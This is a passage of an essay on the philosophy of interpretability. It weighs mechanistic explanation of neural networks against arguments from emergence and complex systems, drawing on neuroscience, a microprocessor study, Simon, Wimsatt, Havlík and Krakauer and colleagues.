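The two cells' signals add up to P + V + S, the complete command for the eye muscles. Neither cell carries that command alone, and someone who recorded only from cell 1 might mistake it for a slightly imprecise head-movement cell.

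Robinson criticized descriptions of the whole system almost as strongly. Such descriptions cover what the system does but leave open how it does it. Engineers, for example, draw the part that turns eye velocity into eye position as a labelled box. Two such diagrams can predict exactly the same eye movements even if only one of them has feedback at a given place. Robinson's trained network contained both kinds of pathway, so asking which diagram is right may be pointless.

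The best reply to Robinson comes from his own example, the eye-movement system. He grants that it is simple enough for people to understand how its cells relate to its behaviour, and the formula for R is part of that understanding. Because the signals simply add up, a linear probe on enough different cells can recover each command. His evidence counts only against explaining cells one at a time, rather than together. He feared that more complicated systems would be worse. The modular-addition network is more complicated in one respect, since its units have to approximate multiplication, yet Nanda and colleagues worked out how its waves combine.

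### A chip studied as if it were a brain

Robinson had no fully understood brain on which to test the usual methods. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested them on a computer chip, the MOS 6502, which ran several early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, and a simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour.

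They ran the equivalent of an ablation experiment, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling a single transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

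In the chip studied in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", a transistor helps to do something like adding two numbers. Some transistors happened to be needed by one game during start-up and not by the others, but it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors" for that reason. Recording the transistors' activity was misleading too. The activity of some varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five examples in the paper has a direct role in setting it.

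Methods that analysed the whole chip did little better. Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Some of the patterns matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip computes. An algorithm that sorted the transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

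The chip in this study is one of the best examples of a system that can be explained by its parts. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of the unit that does arithmetic. People sometimes cite the study as evidence against this kind of explanation, but Jonas and Kording blame the methods. They recommend experiments that isolate one computation. They also recommend better theories, since someone who knows that chips contain adders can look for one.

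Nanda and colleagues had both advantages, since their network did only one task and they knew from school trigonometry what to look for. Jonas and Kording describe a demanding standard, on which understanding a part means being able to replace it with a synthetic one. Nanda and colleagues also came close to meeting this standard when they replaced most of the network's units with short formulas.

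An obvious weakness of the comparison is that people designed the chip in modules. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a similar hierarchy. The same doubt applies to trained networks.

### The case for working from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that large networks are more like the weather than like a chip. They see these networks as complex systems, with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers shouldn't start from neurons and circuits either.

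They also point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation existed, they say, someone could probably have built a much smaller model instead. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, where the dangerous failures tend to occur.

The first half of the size argument is sound, and work on small networks supports it. Once Goworek and colleagues had explained the Breakout network, they also had an ordinary program that could replace it. But the comparison between terabytes and a paragraph assumes that the paragraph must cover everything the model can do, whereas an explanation can cover a single ability. Even that explanation may be very long if the ability depends on many separate facts, as ESM-2's knowledge of protein contacts seems to.

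Rare cases don't always need long explanations. For example, "KataGo evaluates large closed rings as safe" predicts a failure that almost never comes up in ordinary play. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly answer that researchers found this failure by attacking the program, not by examining its units.

Their other evidence is the field's record of disappointing results. They list heat maps that barely changed when researchers randomised some of a network's layers, and a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning vanished when researchers tried other texts. DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handle one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The list is fair, but it stops in May 2025, before the interventions on ESMFold and on Leela's larger network and the recent work on reading neurons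 directly.

Instead, they recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. In practice such a pattern is usually a direction in activation space. Lu and colleagues used one for electric charge in ESMFold, and Sandmann and colleagues used one for sensitivity to threats in Leela. A direction is a combination of units, often within one layer, so this kind of top-down study doesn't treat the network as an indivisible whole.

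Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers, and conclude that how the parts are organised matters more than the parts themselves. But redundancy would also produce this result, and some layers, such as Leela's last, matter a great deal.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the opposite assumption, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. They call this a hypothesis, which seems right, since it holds for modular addition but that doesn't show that it holds for a network with billions of weights.

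### Systems that nearly come apart

Calling something a complex system doesn't show that it resists explanation by parts. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, defined a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a way that isn't simple. Even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction can't easily infer what the whole will do. Simon thought someone could therefore believe in explanation by parts in principle and still be a "pragmatic holist". But most of his essay explains why complex systems are usually easier to understand than this difficulty suggests.

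Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. Hora builds stable pieces of ten parts, then joins ten of those, and so on, so an interruption loses him only the piece he is working on. Simon estimated that, with a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. He concluded that complicated things that arise step by step will mostly consist of stable smaller ones.

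Such systems tend to be "nearly decomposable", meaning that parts interact strongly within a group and weakly between groups. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles in one room start at 10 and 30 degrees, and those in an identical room at 20 and 40, the rooms are at about 20 and 30 degrees throughout after a few hours, and both are at 25 after several days. Over the first few hours, each room can be understood on its own. After that, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the changes, because a room affects its neighbour only through its average temperature.

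Researchers can measure whether a trained network has this structure, and Lin and colleagues have in effect done so for a large Leela network. Features for one move strongly affected other features for that move but only weakly affected features for a rival move, which is the pattern Simon described. The output step also fits his description. Once the network has computed the scores, a move's rivals affect its probability only through one number, the sum of the exponentials of their scores.

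The separation isn't perfect, since the pawn feature on g2 affected the scores of three moves at once.

There is also less reason to expect nearly decomposable structure in networks than in living things. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, and interruptions don't undo its unfinished work, so Simon's watchmaker argument hardly applies to it. Simon also says that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of all imaginable systems, even though they are common in nature.

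### Unpredictable before training, explicable after it

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes a more philosophical case about deep networks, focusing on language models. Each unit does simple arithmetic that people fully understand. The ability to recognise a cat, however, belongs to the model, not to any one unit or layer. It comes from many units acting together, and Havlík sees no way to work out their combined result from what each one does. He concludes that such abilities are emergent in the same sense as many phenomena in physics and biology.

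Part of his evidence is that training is sensitive to small changes. He cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 had as much effect as choosing all new starting weights. He compares this to the weather, where tiny differences grow until they alter the forecast.

Havlík also draws on the philosopher Mark Bedau, who in 1997 called a system weakly emergent if its large-scale behaviour follows from its parts but nobody can derive it without simulating the system step by step. Bedau's examples were cellular automata, grids of cells that repeatedly update according to simple rules. Havlík suggests that simulating a network would mean training it, so the only way to find out which abilities it will acquire is to train it.

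That may well be true, but it concerns what training will produce. Explaining what the fixed weights do after training is a different problem. Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when their network's test accuracy would jump, yet they could explain the finished network very well. Some outcomes are also predictable even when training is sensitive. Separate AlphaZero runs came to prefer different opening moves, but chess concepts developed in much the same way in the two runs that researchers probed.

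Havlík also makes a claim about finished networks. Writing about grokking, he says that a detailed description of every neuron gives no satisfactory way, even in principle, to deduce how the system generalises. The modular-addition network is a counterexample, because the formulas for its units, together with the output weights, show why it gives the right answer for pairs that were not in its training data. Havlík could object that this is one tiny network, and that the researchers needed to know about sines and cosines to understand the units. The second objection is a good one, but it is a reason to study units and overall behaviour together.

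### What would count as emergence

Philosophers and scientists have proposed several tests for emergence, and a network can easily pass one and fail another. The philosopher William Wimsatt, in *Aggregativity*, starts with properties that don't emerge, in which the whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. Mass is the standard example. A pile of bricks weighs the same however someone stacks them. If rearranging the parts changes a property, that is a sign of emergence, and Wimsatt stresses that people may still be able to explain the property by its parts. (He lists three other conditions, about changing the number of parts, taking the system apart and reassembling it, and whether the parts help or hinder one another.)

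The exclusive-or network passes this test for emergence. If its two hidden units swap output weights, the outputs for the four inputs become 0, −2, −2 and −3, so the network no longer computes exclusive-or. If the units keep all their own connections and only change places in the list, the outputs stay the same. The arrangement that matters in a network is therefore the pattern of connections. Practically every ability of every network is emergent by this standard, including those that people understand completely.

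*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets a much higher standard for emergence. It says that a system has emergent properties only if a few large-scale variables provide a new, shorter description of the system and are enough to predict its behavior without the small-scale detail. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and other bulk properties, without knowing where any molecule is.

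On this view, sudden improvement proves very little. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a test of three-digit addition on which language models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights scored 1%, 8% and 80%. Part of such a jump can come from the scoring. If an answer has four digits and counts only when all four are right, and errors are independent, those scores correspond to getting 32%, 53% and 95% of single digits right, which looks more like steady progress. Even a real jump wouldn't prove much, because an ordinary computer program can also fail completely until someone adds its last line.

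Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence for language models incomplete, even in the most interesting case. One transformer, trained only on lists of legal moves in Othello, seemed to have formed an internal picture of the board, which would be the right kind of large-scale variable. But a later study described the picture as a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network uses it. They also cite Anthropic researchers who found that faithfully describing even simple responses of a language model required an overwhelmingly large causal graph.

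People may not have names for the variables. Sharkey and colleagues reason that an AI that outperforms human-designed tools in some science probably represents something about the world that people don't yet know.

### Knowledge in and knowledge out

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two ways structure can arise. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts following simple rules produce it together, as when the atoms in a quartz crystal produce an electrical response to pressure. In "knowledge-in" emergence, which occurs in brains, economies and language models, much of the structure comes from a complicated environment, and learning or evolution adjusts the parts one by one to fit it.

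The distinction matters because training can put an ability into a network much as a programmer would. Krakauer and colleagues wouldn't call the result emergent just because nobody wrote the code. To show emergence in a knowledge-in system, researchers have to look inside and identify both the local mechanism and the large-scale variables that can stand in for that mechanism. In the extreme case, a model would match every detail of its environment and have no shorter description.

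ESM-2 seems to lie some way towards that extreme, because it has memorized a lot about which motifs touch. AlphaZero is harder to place. Training set each of its weights separately, as in any knowledge-in system, but the only outside information was the rules of chess, so nearly all of its knowledge came from those very simple rules.

Krakauer and colleagues agree with Havlík that emergence should be defined by what happens inside the network, not by sudden jumps. But Havlík treats the failure to derive an ability from the units as the mark of emergence, whereas Krakauer and colleagues require a successful theory at a higher level. By their standard, finding a short explanation of a network is evidence for emergence, though it is commonly taken as evidence against it.

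The table matches these tests to the readings of "emerges from the whole" and applies them to the modular-addition network.

| Test | Closest reading of "emerges from the whole" | Modular-addition network | What a pass lets one predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havlík: the ability belongs to no single unit | No unit has the ability | Passes | Very little, since nearly every network passes |
| Wimsatt: rearranging the parts changes the property | The ability depends on the connections | Passes | Rewiring will change the output |
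| Bedau: only simulation gives the result | Nothing shorter than running the network will do | Fails, because ordinary arithmetic gives its answers | Nothing without running the network |
| Krakauer and colleagues: a few new variables replace the detail | The opposite of the reading above | Probably passes, with angles as the variables | The output for new inputs, without tracking every unit |

### Theories borrowed from physics

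A theory can also make useful predictions without describing the units. Havlík quotes OpenAI researchers who found in 2020 that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as the number of weights, the amount of text and the computing power grow. They compared this to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and ignores most details of its molecules. Such a curve predicts a network's average error before it is trained, but it doesn't predict which abilities the network will have or explain why it gives a particular answer.

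The OpenAI researchers hoped for a deeper theory from which such curves would follow, as the gas laws follow from the statistics of molecules. Havlík warns that the derivation of the gas laws is itself disputed, because it needs some large-scale information.

The physicist Surya Ganguli and his colleagues Andrew Saxe and James McClelland derived part of such a theory for networks without the nonlinear step. In the smallest case, a network multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b. Training should make the product u = a·b equal to s, the strength of some relation in the data. If the two weights start out equal and training takes very small steps, the product grows at the rate

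du/dt = 2u·(s − u)

This rate is close to zero when u is small, highest when u is half of s, and close to zero again as u approaches s. Progress therefore has a plateau, a fairly sudden rise and another plateau, even though the training procedure stays the same. Starting from u = 0.001, a relation of strength 1 is half learned at time 3.5, and one of strength 0.5 is half learned at time 6.2.

With many inputs, the theory predicts that such a network will learn the regularities in its data from strongest to weakest, and roughly when it will learn each one. This prediction doesn't require examining any unit. But many pairs of weights have the same product, so the theory doesn't predict the value of any one weight. It also covers only networks without nonlinear steps, which can't even compute exclusive-or.

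Krakauer and colleagues describe work by Guth and Ménard that comes closer to connecting the two levels in a convolutional network. As networks grow, their error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again. At the peak between the two falls, the statistical pattern of the weights changed from one mathematical form to another. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as evidence of an emergent capability because a change inside the network accompanies the change in performance. If the link holds in other networks, researchers could tell from the weights whether a network has gone through this reorganisation, but not what it has learned.

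### Explaining several levels at once

Neuroscientists have long had a way to study a system at more than one level. Jonas and Kording cite a scheme by David Marr and Tomaso Poggio that separates the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Researchers know all three for most of the modular-addition network, and each helps predict something different.

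| Level | Description | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Add two numbers modulo 113 | The answer to any pair of numbers |
| Procedure | Rotate around a circle at five frequencies | The damage from removing those frequencies |
| Parts | Units whose activations rise and fall in waves | The activation of a given unit for a given pair |

Someone who knew only the problem couldn't tell this network from one that uses the "pizza" procedure, since both give the same answers.

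In a later article, Wimsatt recommends that an explanation state its lowest and highest levels. The lowest is the most detailed level at which the explanation needs to name particular parts. To explain how a gene's position affects its activity, a biologist has to describe how genes control one another but can leave out the physics of electrons. The highest level must be broad enough to include everything that contributes to the result.

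For a network, the lowest level might be units or directions in activation space, depending on the case. The highest level is easy to set too low, because an explanation may need to include things outside the network. An explanation of AlphaZero's superhuman play has to include the tree search, which isn't part of the network. An explanation of KataGo's trouble with rings probably has to include the self-play games, because they rarely contain a large ring in danger.
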